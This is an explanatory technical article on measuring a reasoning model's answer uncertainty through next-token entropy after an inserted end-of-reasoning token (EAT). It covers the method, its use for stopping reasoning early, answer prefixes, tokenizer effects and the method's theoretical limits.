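# Next-Token Entropy After the End of Reasoning as a Measure of Answer Uncertainty

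## Background: reasoning traces, sampled answers and entropy

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long stretch of reasoning before it answers a question. The reasoning and the answer form a single stream of text, separated by a special marker. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how certain the model is of its answer by inserting the marker and computing the entropy, a standard measure of spread, of the probabilities the model assigns to the next piece of text. This takes much less computation than the usual method, which is to have the model answer many times and measure how far the answers agree.

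### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models process text as tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Model use is also priced by the token, and OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though they don't appear in the answer the user sees.

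Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. The distribution puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over several words after "My favourite colour is".

Each forward pass, or run of the model over the text, produces one such distribution. To generate a sentence, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until a stop marker appears or the text reaches the token limit. The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random sampling is common with reasoning models, and it is why the same model can give different answers to the same question.

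### How a reasoning model's output is laid out

The text follows a fixed order of question, start-of-reasoning token, reasoning trace, end-of-reasoning token and answer. The model learns this layout in training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave the first version of its model a template with separate places for reasoning and answer. It also rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in the right tags, and gave this reward the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. Wang and colleagues note that traces often run to more than 5,000 tokens, whereas an ordinary model told to "think step by step" writes a few hundred.

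The end-of-reasoning token is an ordinary vocabulary entry. The model normally produces it when the trace is done, but an outside program can insert it sooner. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did this to cap the length of reasoning. Once a trace reached the limit, they appended the token, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gave the best answer it had so far. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, describes a similar method, which inserts a sentence about limited time and then the closing tag. Qwen's developers had not trained the models to answer from half-finished reasoning, but the models could do so once they had learned to answer both with reasoning and without it.

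The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) records that on a non-trivial fraction of prompts, two small Qwen models never closed the reasoning trace and kept generating until they filled the available context. The evaluators had to force them to end the trace after 32,000 tokens.

Forcing an answer does not always stop the reasoning, however. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the token partway through the traces of four models and counted how often a second end-of-reasoning token appeared later, usually after text that was plainly more reasoning. This happened in 33.9% of cases for QwQ-32B with one method of choosing the stopping point and 22.8% with another, but in under 3% for Qwen3-14B with either method. They compared forced endings with natural ones on only one model and benchmark, and there no second token followed a natural ending. An answer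 forced from an unfinished trace is therefore slightly artificial, to a degree that depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues force answers, they add the fixed string "Final answer:" after the token so that the model starts answering instead of continuing to reason.

### Shannon entropy

Entropy turns a whole distribution into one number. For probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

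Entropy computed with the natural logarithm, ln, is measured in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one option has probability 1 and highest when all options are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats.

If a model puts a probability of 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others, the most likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.030, or about 0.03 nats, to the entropy. Each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.046 nats. The total is 0.17 nats, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the three unlikely tokens. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty.

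| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of equal options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |

Entropy does not depend on which answer is correct, so a model that assigns probability 0.97 to a wrong answer can have the same entropy as one that assigns 0.97 to the right answer.

### Rollouts and how to score them

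An answer rollout is one complete answer generated from a given reasoning trace, whether or not the trace is finished. Answers are sampled randomly, so rollouts from the same trace can differ. Pass@1 (Avg@K) is the share of K rollouts that are correct, and it estimates the chance that a single answer sampled from that trace would be correct. For example, if 96 of 128 rollouts are correct, Pass@1 (Avg@128) is 0.75.

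Pass@1 is easy to confuse with two related quantities. The first is Pass@K, the main metric in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. A model that is right half the time has a Pass@1 of 0.5, but its Pass@4 over four independent attempts is about 0.94. The second is the average score over fresh attempts, each with its own reasoning. The Qwen3 developers use this average to score mathematics contests, sampling 64 responses to each question. Wang and colleagues instead hold the reasoning trace fixed and redraw only the answer. The two results can differ a lot. If half of a model's traces lead firmly to the right answer and half lead firmly to a wrong one, its average over fresh attempts is 0.5, but its Pass@1 on any single finished trace is either 1 or 0.

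The settings for the random draw also affect which tokens appear. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 0.6, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the total. The first distribution in the table gives one token 97%, so all 128 rollouts would open with that token. The other 3% would affect only the entropy, which Wang and colleagues compute over the full vocabulary.

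There are two standard ways to check whether a model's uncertainty tracks the correctness of its answers. Calibration concerns stated probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, then about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, for example, are correct. AUROC concerns only ranking. It is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct answers have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and two wrong ones have entropies of 0.5 and 1.2. The correct answer has the lower entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so low entropy has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83, as a sign of correctness.

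A score can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. A model that assigned 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC but be poorly calibrated, because every answer it scored at 0.98 would be wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are often "well calibrated", but they mean that the level of uncertainty is informative about correctness, which is closer to what AUROC measures. An entropy must be converted into a probability of being right before it can be calibrated in the strict sense.

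Most of the measurements use three sets of questions:

- MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems from high-school mathematics, including algebra and number theory.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies 30 harder problems a year, each with a whole number from 000 to 999 as its answer.
- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four options each. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it keeps only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

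Wang and colleagues also use an open-ended version of GPQA-Diamond, in which the model has to come up with the answer itself.

### Overthinking

Wang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, for the first seven digits of pi. The first paragraph of the trace contains the correct answer, 3.141592, but miscounts those digits as eight. More than ten further paragraphs follow, with repeated recounts, reversals on whether the 3 before the decimal point counts, and speculation about whether the user is a student doing homework. The final answer is 3.141592, with 1415926 added in case the user wanted the digits after the decimal point. The question is slightly ambiguous, which could justify a sentence or two of this, but ten paragraphs are harder to justify.

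A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after further reasoning has stopped improving the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, in which the extra reasoning leaves a correct answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches the correct answer and then abandons it for a wrong one. The pi trace is an example of the verbose form, and the only harm is wasted tokens.

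How much of a typical trace is surplus depends on where one starts counting. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts from the earliest step at which a trial answer matches the model's eventual answer, and finds that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after that step, across five models and five benchmarks. Those tokens are not necessarily all wasted, because an early match may be a lucky guess, the model may switch to another answer and then return, and the eventual answer may be wrong.

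In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a 14-billion-parameter model could still answer correctly from part of its reasoning. They let the model finish its traces, cut them at various points and forced an answer from what was left. Of the MATH-500 questions the model had originally answered correctly, it still got 60.8% right with only the first 20% of its reasoning steps. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was 35.1%, though random guessing among the four options would get about 25% right.

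A single forced answer at each cut cannot show whether the model has settled on a correct answer or was right by chance, so Wang and colleagues forced the model to answer 128 times after each paragraph of the trace. They computed Pass@1 (Avg@128) at each point, which gives a curve of the chance of a correct answer as the reasoning proceeds. On questions the model can solve, the curve tends to start near zero, rise to a stretch where the model is right some of the time, and flatten once nearly every rollout gives the same correct answer. On some questions it flattens within the first 10–20% of the token budget, long before the model ends the trace on its own, and the extra tokens after that point do not improve accuracy.

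This holds for some questions but not all. On some of the hardest, the curve never rises, and on a few it declines as the reasoning goes on. Wang and colleagues also generated only one trace per question, so each curve describes that trace and may not be typical of the question. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which sampled 16 traces per question and forced 16 answers at each position it probed, suggests that this limitation matters. It found substantial overthinking in all six models, but the extent varied between traces that the same model had written for the same question.

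The 128 rollouts work well for research but are impractical to run while a user waits. The traces and rollouts that Wang and colleagues released took more than 20,000 hours of GPU time. Computing Pass@1 also requires the correct answer, which isn't available when a user asks a real question. Agreement among the rollouts can be measured without the correct answer, and on questions the model solves, the rollouts converge on one answer as Pass@1 levels off. But measuring agreement still requires generating the rollouts, while a next-token distribution takes only a single forward pass. The question is whether one number from that distribution, read where the answer begins, can replace the 128 rollouts.

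## How the reading is taken

EAT is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution after the question, the reasoning trace so far and an end-of-reasoning token:

EAT = H(f(question, r₁, …, rₙ, end-of-reasoning token))

Here r₁ to rₙ are the paragraphs the model has written so far, f gives the next-token distribution for that text, and H is Shannon entropy. Wang and colleagues also put a line break after the end-of-reasoning token and, in their early-exit experiments, a short phrase after that.

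To take one reading while the model is reasoning, the software goes through five steps:

1. It pauses the model at the end of a paragraph.
2. It appends the end-of-reasoning token and whatever is to follow it.
3. It runs the model once over the added tokens. The model's intermediate results for the question and the trace are still in memory, so it does not have to process that text again.
4. It computes the entropy from the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary.
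5. It deletes the added tokens and lets the model carry on with the next paragraph.

The software computes the entropy directly from the next-token distribution, without sampling a token, so the model writes no answer. Repeated readings of the same trace with the same model therefore give the same number, whereas two sets of rollouts usually give different results. Each reading takes about as much compute as generating one extra token.

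Deleting the added tokens leaves the trace as it would have been without the reading. This let Wang and colleagues save each finished trace and compute the entropy at every paragraph break afterwards.

The paper describes EAT as a measure of information gain. The entropy after an empty trace is constant for a given question, so the drop from that value to the current EAT measures how much the reasoning has narrowed down the next token. The gain can also shrink, for example if a new paragraph casts doubt on an earlier result.

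### Natural and inserted endings

A reading can come at either of two points, which are easy to confuse. One is when the model ends its own reasoning. This gives a single reading of how uncertain the model is about the answer it is about to give. Without an added phrase, the reading takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the next-token distribution anyway to start its answer.

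Programs can also take a reading by inserting the end-of-reasoning token into an unfinished trace, usually many times over. These readings apply to the answer the model would give if it had to stop at that point. *ESTAR* (2026), a paper on training models to stop early, formally defines a forced early stop as appending the end-of-reasoning token after the first t tokens of the trace and taking whatever answer follows. Each t therefore has its own probability distribution over complete answers, but EAT is the entropy of only the first token.

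*ESTAR* also defines a measure of how much that distribution should still change if the model keeps reasoning. Stopping is safe when the remaining change is too small to alter which answer is most likely. EAT does not measure this directly. A model can put nearly all the probability on one answer halfway through its trace, then correct a mistake and put nearly all of it on another.

A trace that reaches its token limit belongs with the inserted endings, even if it gets only one reading, because the software ended it. Koh and colleagues found that some models keep reasoning after a forced ending, both at token limits and at early stops. In an appendix, they extend their comparison with natural endings to all four models and five benchmarks, and no second end-of-reasoning token followed a natural ending in any model or benchmark.

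Models resume reasoning most often when the program cuts the most. On MATH-500, Koh and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. A second token was rare when the early stop removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of cases when it removed more than nine-tenths. It was also more common when a trial answer at the stopping point was wrong. "Wait" appeared many times in the text before the second token but hardly ever after it.

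Part of the cause seems to be that the model gives the inserted token too little attention weight when it computes later tokens. When Koh and colleagues raised that weight in the 14-billion-parameter model, the average rate of second tokens fell from 16.3% to 3.8%. The same change had much less effect on QwQ-32B, which the researchers suspect has learned to write this way.

A reading does not generate any text, so resumed reasoning can't lengthen it, but it could still distort the entropy. Suppose a model would give only one answer but, after an inserted ending, is equally likely to start that answer or to write "Wait". The entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for a model equally likely to start either of two answers. If the model is instead almost certain to write "Wait", the entropy is close to zero even though the model is not about to answer. Koh and colleagues counted second end-of-reasoning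 tokens and did not measure entropy, so their rates show which models' readings could be distorted but not by how much.

### What the next token is, and the answer prefix

Even when a model does start answering, it rarely begins with the answer itself. According to Koh and colleagues, the standard format of the Qwen3 models and the distilled DeepSeek models has two line breaks after the end-of-reasoning token. Entropy computed directly after that token would therefore mostly measure uncertainty about a line break, which the model can predict whether or not it has solved the problem. This is presumably why Wang and colleagues include a line break in the formula they use.

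After the line break, the model may write several introductory words before it gives the answer itself. In the pi example, it opened with "The first seven digits of Pi", and the digit 3 came only after eleven words and a pair of asterisks for bold type. Wang and colleagues note that answers to their test questions also sometimes begin with a summary of the reasoning.

Wording can make the entropy too low or too high as a measure of uncertainty about the answer. If a model puts a probability of 0.97 on "The" and 0.01 on each of three other openings, the entropy is 0.17 nats, even if the number later in the sentence is a guess. If the model is equally likely to open with "The", "To", "So" or an asterisk, the entropy is 1.39 nats, even if it would give the same number every time.

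An answer prefix is a fixed string, such as "The final answer: ", placed after the end-of-reasoning token so that the next token belongs to the answer itself rather than to introductory wording.

| Text after the trace | Likely next token |
|---|---|
| End-of-reasoning token | A line break |
| End-of-reasoning token, line break | "The", a formatting mark, sometimes a digit |
| End-of-reasoning token, line break, "The final answer: " | The first digit or letter of the answer |

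Whether the prefix is necessary depends on the model. Wang and colleagues had four models compute EAT, with and without the prefix, on traces that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B generated for MATH-500 questions. For two distilled DeepSeek models from early 2025, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the entropy settled along with Pass@1 only when the prefix was included. For two later models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, it also did so without the prefix. All four models used the same traces, so the difference must come from the models computing EAT rather than the traces. However, the evidence consists of example curves, which don't show what changed between the older and newer models.

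Wang and colleagues also measured how much the prefix helps when using EAT to decide when to stop reasoning. For three reasoning models on MATH-500, they varied the stopping threshold, plotted accuracy against the number of tokens used, and computed the area under the curve. A larger area means higher accuracy for the same number of tokens. The prefix increased the area slightly for every moving-average length they used to smooth the readings. EAT without the prefix still did better than a fixed token limit.

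The model processes all the prefix tokens in the same forward pass, so adding the prefix takes almost no extra compute. There is little reason to omit it when the form of the answer is known in advance. The prefix has to suit the task, though, and it is not obvious what it should be for a request such as "explain the causes of the First World War", where no single token starts the part of the answer that matters.

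Such a cue also makes the model more likely to stop reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, Koh and colleagues placed a template for a boxed answer right after the inserted end-of-reasoning token, which cut the rate at which the model produced a second such token from 16.3% to 1.6%. Placing a phrase that announces the answer just before the inserted token cut the rate to 0.1%. Neither cue lowered accuracy.

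These details make it hard to compare results from different implementations. *interwhen* (2026), which presents a framework for checking a model's reasoning as it is written, includes an independent test of EAT. Its description of the method includes the end-of-reasoning token but neither a line break nor a prefix. The test stops reasoning when the averaged entropy is low, whereas Wang and colleagues stop when it has become steady. One of the three models tested is QwQ-32B, which was the most prone to resume reasoning in the tests by Koh and colleagues. The description may be abbreviated, but if it is complete, the test uses a somewhat different measurement that is more easily affected by the model's choice of wording.

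### Entropy inside the trace

A simpler method leaves out the end-of-reasoning token and computes the entropy after an ordinary paragraph break, where the next token opens another paragraph of reasoning. This takes no more compute than EAT. Wang and colleagues plotted both measures for the same traces and found that the entropy after a paragraph break was much noisier and had no clear relation to Pass@1. They suspect that it depends on the stage of the reasoning, such as whether the model is in the middle of a step or about to start another round of revision. For example, a model that would already answer 42 consistently may still give similar probabilities to "Wait", "So" and "Let me check" as its next words.

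*ETR* (2026) describes a way of training models to reason more briefly by rewarding a downward trend in entropy. The method averages entropy over whole paragraphs. When the researchers applied it to single tokens instead, the average trace shrank from 8,474 tokens to 1,536, but accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.3%. They attributed this to single-token entropy varying mostly with word choice rather than with doubts about the logic.

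Entropy inside the trace can still be useful. *ERR+* (2026) tracks a running average of entropy over all the tokens of a trace. On mathematics problems, this average fell more sharply in traces that ended in a correct answer than in those that ended in a wrong one. Averaging over hundreds of tokens probably cancels much of the noise from wording, which a reading from a single token after each paragraph break cannot do. The comparison is also meant to separate good traces from bad ones, whereas EAT is meant to track whether the model has an answer at a particular point in one trace.

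A third option is to let the model write out a short trial answer and average the entropy over all of its tokens. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this after a prompt such as "The answer is", followed by the opening of a box. For a trial answer of m tokens, their measure is

(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ) / m

where H₁ is the entropy of the first token, H₂ that of the second given the first, and so on. Unlike EAT, this covers doubts that arise after the first token, but the model has to generate the trial answer every time. Averaging can also dilute the doubt. If a model hesitates between two ten-token answers that differ from the first token on, and has no doubts once it has chosen, H₁ is 0.69 nats and the average is only 0.07.

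### How often to read

Wang and colleagues took a reading after every paragraph, mainly because they were already computing Pass@1 there. Paragraphs were fairly even in length in the models they studied, but a single step in the argument, such as a calculation, may span several. In one trace, they marked by hand the paragraphs that stated an answer. The readings at those paragraphs fell much more smoothly than the full series, which had many small bumps. This suggests, though from only one trace, that some of the bumps come from taking readings in the middle of a calculation.

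Wang and colleagues also took readings every 50, 100 and 200 tokens, which gives 100, 50 and 25 readings on a 5,000-token trace. The curves kept the same overall shape and still followed Pass@1, but became smoother as the intervals widened. They could not calculate how many tokens these schedules would save because they had no accuracy figures for the points between paragraphs.

A fixed interval works even for models that don't divide their reasoning into paragraphs, and for services that deliver the trace in pieces. When Wang and colleagues tried EAT on Claude 3.7, using a second model to take the readings, the reasoning arrived in blocks of about five tokens, and they took a reading every 20 blocks. But with a fixed interval, the inserted ending may fall in the middle of a sentence or an equation.

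Single readings are noisy on any schedule. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) treat entropy after the end-of-reasoning token as one of several signals computable from a partial trace, and note that users often smooth such signals before acting on them.

### When only the top probabilities are available

Computing the entropy over the full vocabulary requires the probabilities of all tokens, but commercial services often return only some of them. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek gave users only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which makes the computed entropy slightly too low.

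*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) sets out how to bound the error. The missing entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the hidden tokens, and it is largest when they are all equally likely. If the hidden tokens have a total probability Q and there are N of them, the missing part is therefore at most

Q ln(N / Q)

*HALT* (2026) gives an idea of the size of Q. Across 12 language models, the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability. With 100,000 hidden tokens, the entropy calculation could miss at most about 0.73 nats when the top 20 hold 95%, and 0.05 nats when they hold 99.7%. The real error should be well below these limits, because the hidden probabilities are far from equal. *HALT* rescales the 20 visible probabilities to sum to 1 before computing the entropy.

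The 20 most likely tokens seem to be enough to track changes in entropy. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 and full-vocabulary entropy, although it measured this during model training, not at the end of reasoning.

Entropy over the top 20 tokens correlates almost perfectly with full-vocabulary entropy, but the values can differ, so a threshold chosen with full-vocabulary entropy may need adjusting for the top 20. A service that returns probabilities can be used for EAT only if it also lets the user insert an ending into the trace. Otherwise the readings have to come from a second model.

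## Why one token can stand for a whole answer, and when it cannot

EAT measures the entropy of a single token, but a user wants to know how uncertain the model is about the whole answer. The argument for using EAT as a guide to that uncertainty combines the chain rule for entropy, which is a theorem, with assumptions about how models word their answers. These assumptions hold for some kinds of answer and fail for others.

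### The chain rule

A model that writes an answer of N tokens makes N random choices in a row, T₁ to T_N. Wang and colleagues split the entropy of the whole string into one term per choice:

H(T₁, …, T_N) = H(T₁) + E[H(T₂ | T₁)] + … + E[H(T_N | T₁, …, T_{N−1})]

The first term is EAT. Each later term is the entropy of the next token given the tokens before it, and E is the average over all possible beginnings of the answer, weighted by their probabilities. The average has to cover every branch because, as *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) points out, adding up the entropies along one generated answer gives the uncertainty of that path only.

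Suppose a model would answer 12 half the time, 17 a quarter of the time and 30 a quarter of the time, and each digit is a separate token. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.75 and 3 with probability 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.56 nats. After a 1, the second digit is 2 or 7 with odds of two to one, which gives 0.64 nats. After a 3, the second digit is always 0, which gives zero. The second digit therefore adds 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.48 nats on average. The total is 1.04 nats, the same as the entropy computed directly from the three answers. EAT would be 0.56 nats, about half the total.

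None of the terms can be negative, so EAT can't exceed the entropy of the string. If EAT is high, the model is at least that uncertain about what it will write. If the model would write the same string nearly every time, EAT has to be close to zero, which is why it must fall on questions where the rollouts end up identical.

The converse does not hold. A low EAT limits only the first term, and the others can be as large as they like.

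Two different strings can also give the same answer, and grouping strings by meaning can lower the entropy but never raise it. The entropy over answers, like EAT, is therefore at most the entropy over strings, but EAT can be higher or lower than the entropy over answers.

The bound also applies only when both sides come from the same probabilities. EAT includes unlikely tokens that the sampling settings remove from the rollouts, so it can exceed the entropy among the rollouts. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, EAT is 0.33 nats, but under Wang and colleagues' sampling settings every rollout starts with the same token.

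### Shared first tokens and different wordings

EAT can be lower or higher than the entropy over answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer 12 or 17 and writes one digit per token. The first token is certain to be 1, so EAT is zero, although the entropy over answers is 0.69 nats. If the model is instead certain of 12 but equally likely to open with "The" or "So", EAT is 0.69 nats and the entropy over answers is zero.

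An answer prefix fixes the second problem but not the first.

| What the model might write | EAT without prefix | EAT with prefix | Entropy over answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 17, with no introduction | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| "The" or "So", then always 12 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| "The" or "So", then 12 or 17 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the last row, EAT without the prefix equals the entropy over answers only because the uncertainty about wording happens to be as large as the uncertainty about the number. With the prefix, EAT is zero, even though the model is equally likely to give either of two answers.

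Options in a multiple-choice test can also share a first token. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, had Qwen models choose among numbered options without writing any text. They started the reply with "Best answer: [" and compared the probabilities of the possible continuations, "1]", "2]" and so on. Of the 800 questions they used from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, 658 have ten options, and options 1 and 10 share their first token. If a model gave each of those two a probability of one half, EAT would be zero.

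Li and Wagle scored the whole continuation, including the closing bracket, which separates "1]" from "10]" at the second token. The shared first token still seemed to matter once they trained the models, though they don't know exactly why. On the ten-option questions, their 4-billion-parameter model's picks of option 10 fell from 45 to 24 after training, while its picks of option 1 rose from 123 to 147. A smaller model's picks of option 10 fell from 18 to 2.

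Their method can compute the entropy over whole answers when the possible answers are known in advance, which they are not for an open-ended mathematics question. After one pass over the prompt, it needs at most one to three short further steps to score every option, even when there are more than 150. The scores give a probability for each complete answer, from which the entropy is calculated.

*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested how well the first token reflects the whole answer on short factual questions, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no reasoning trace. Gabriel and Wang computed a confidence score from the entropy of the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and strings such as "Answer:". They compared this score with how often ten sampled answers agreed in meaning with the model's main answer. The correlation was between 0.54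 and 0.76, with a mean of 0.67, so the first token carries much of the information in the full answers, but not all of it.

### How tokenizers split answers

Whether 12 and 17 share a first token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give each digit its own token, while OpenAI's recent open models and newer Llama models have a token for every number of one to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) finds that Gemma, Mistral and Phi also use single-digit tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits, counted from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567.

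The table gives EAT for a model that is equally likely to give either of two numbers, with a prefix in place.

| Splitting of digits | Example | 12 or 17 | 1204 or 1370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | Qwen | 0 | 0 |
| Groups of three from the left | OpenAI's open models | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Groups of three from the right | Arcee Trinity Large | 0.69 | 0 |

Larger tokens also raise the maximum possible EAT. If a model considered all thousand AIME answers equally likely and wrote each with three digits, the entropy over answers would be 6.91 nats. EAT would be 6.91 with three-digit tokens, as in newer Llama models, and 2.30 with one token per digit, as in Qwen models. EAT values from the two are therefore not directly comparable.

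Commercial models may split numbers in other ways. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts for two Claude models that are consistent with groups of three digits, starting from the left. But if a second model is used to measure the entropy, its tokenizer is the one that matters.

Most of the models that Wang and colleagues used to compute EAT are based on Qwen, so a shared first digit could hide uncertainty in their main experiments. EAT still followed Pass@1 on the questions they plotted, possibly because competing answers often start with different digits. If first digits were evenly distributed, two unrelated numbers would start with the same digit only one time in nine. Answers that differ because of an arithmetic slip, such as 126 and 127, would do so much more often.

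Spaces cause the same problem. *Watermark Claims Under Test* also found that Qwen2.5 uses a separate token for the space before a number but joins the space to a following word. If a prefix ends at the colon, the next token before any number is a space, so EAT would measure the model's certainty about the space instead of the number. Wang and colleagues include a trailing space in their definition of the prefix, which fixes this for numbers. If the answer is a word, leaving the space out would probably be better, because the model normally processes the space and the word as one token. Li and Wagle's prefix avoids the problem by ending with an opening bracket.

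Formatting can also come between the prefix and the answer. Wang and colleagues prompted the models to put the final answer in a LaTeX \boxed command. When the model writes the box first, the token after "Final answer:" begins that command whatever the answer is. The rollouts sometimes opened with a summary instead, so EAT may partly measure whether the model is ready to state an answer rather than which answer it would state. This would still track the progress of the reasoning, and it could help explain why EAT works better than the digit examples suggest. For EAT to measure only uncertainty about the answer, the prefix would have to include the opening of the box.

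### The information-gain argument

Wang and colleagues also motivate EAT by information gain, the drop in entropy from its value with an empty trace, so they expect each step of reasoning to lower EAT.

The term has two meanings (Gureckis, 2021, *A Note About Negative Information*). In information theory, it usually means mutual information, which is an average over all possible observations and is never negative. In statistics and cognitive science, it can also mean the change in entropy after one particular observation, which can be positive or negative. Gureckis quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who noted in 1956 that a surprising result can leave an experimenter less sure than before.

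A single reasoning trace corresponds to one observation. Suppose that without reasoning a model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1, an entropy of 0.33 nats. In 80% of its traces, the probability of 7 rises to 1. In the other 20%, the reasoning uncovers a complication and the two answers end up equally likely, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Entropy therefore falls by 0.33 nats in the common case and rises by 0.37 in the rare one. The average reduction is about 0.19 nats, which is the mutual information between the trace and the next token.

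The average gain is guaranteed to be non-negative only if the distribution before reasoning equals the average of the distributions after it. The example meets this condition, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But a language model may not meet it, because the distribution with an empty trace reflects the model's immediate guess, which can differ from what it would say after thinking. Suppose a model gives the obvious wrong answer to a trick question with a probability of 0.99. If it notices the trick in every trace but never resolves it, the entropy rises every time. Gureckis makes the same point about people and experiments, where the gain can be negative even on average when the starting beliefs fit the data badly.

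A rise in EAT may therefore come from the most useful paragraph in the trace rather than from noise. The early-stopping method does not depend on the information-gain argument, because it uses the variance of recent readings, and subtracting them all from the same starting value does not change that variance.

### What the argument leaves open

Wang and colleagues list three questions that the chain rule does not answer.

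- *Does a settled first token cause the rest of the answer to settle?* They suggest that this depends on how the model writes. The first token may signal a high-level plan for the answer, in which case fixing it would fix much of what follows. It may also be no more than the first digit of a number.
- *Why does uncertainty about the answer fall as reasoning proceeds?* Part of the explanation may be that developers train reasoning models to maximise Pass@1, which is highest when every rollout gives the same correct answer. Some researchers describe the same narrowing as a loss of diversity, which can be a problem for tasks such as creative writing.
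- *Why does EAT track correctness?* Wang and colleagues found that the models were often right when they were confident, but they don't know which part of the training produces this.

The most serious gap is that low EAT doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The chain rule would hold equally well for a model that always settled on wrong answers, so any link between low EAT and correctness has to come from the model's training, and only tests against known answers can show how strong it is. Training may also explain the narrowing, but a model that has learned to commit to one answer could commit just as firmly to a wrong one.

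### Multiple choice

The argument is strongest when the answer is one token. If a model answers with one of four letters and nothing else, all the later terms are zero and EAT is exactly the entropy over answers, which is at most 1.39 nats.

This works only if the next token is the option letter. In 2024, many benchmarks scored models by the most probable option letter at the start of the reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these scores heavily misrepresented what the models went on to write, especially on sensitive questions that they might refuse to answer. In *Look at the Text* (2024), one version of Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on the MMLU exam by first token and 50.8% by its written answers, though for a Mistral model the two scores were almost equal. Telling a model to start with the letter did not reliably help.

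A prefix constrains the response more than an instruction does, because it leaves no room for introductory words before the answer. With Li and Wagle's prefix, Qwen3.5-4B without additional training scored 81.4% on JevBench, a test of choices between predefined options, both when they compared probabilities and when the model wrote out its choice. Over six other benchmarks, the average was 78.6% when they compared probabilities and 78.4% when the model wrote out its choice.

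Li and Wagle also tried this after a reasoning trace, where EAT is measured. They let the same model reason for up to 4,096 tokens, closed the trace, added the prefix and compared the options. Accuracy on JevBench rose to 94.8%, and 11 of the 12 remaining errors came from traces that the limit had cut off. They recorded which option ranked highest and did not measure EAT, but the result supports the idea that the probabilities just after the reasoning reflect what the model has worked out.

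### Code and other long outputs

In a long answer, the first token's entropy is a tiny part of the total. A program of 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.05 nats per token has a total of 10 nats. Even if EAT were 0.5 nats, it would account for only a twentieth of that, and a program's first token is often predictable, such as "import" or "def". Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect EAT to be less informative for tasks such as code generation.

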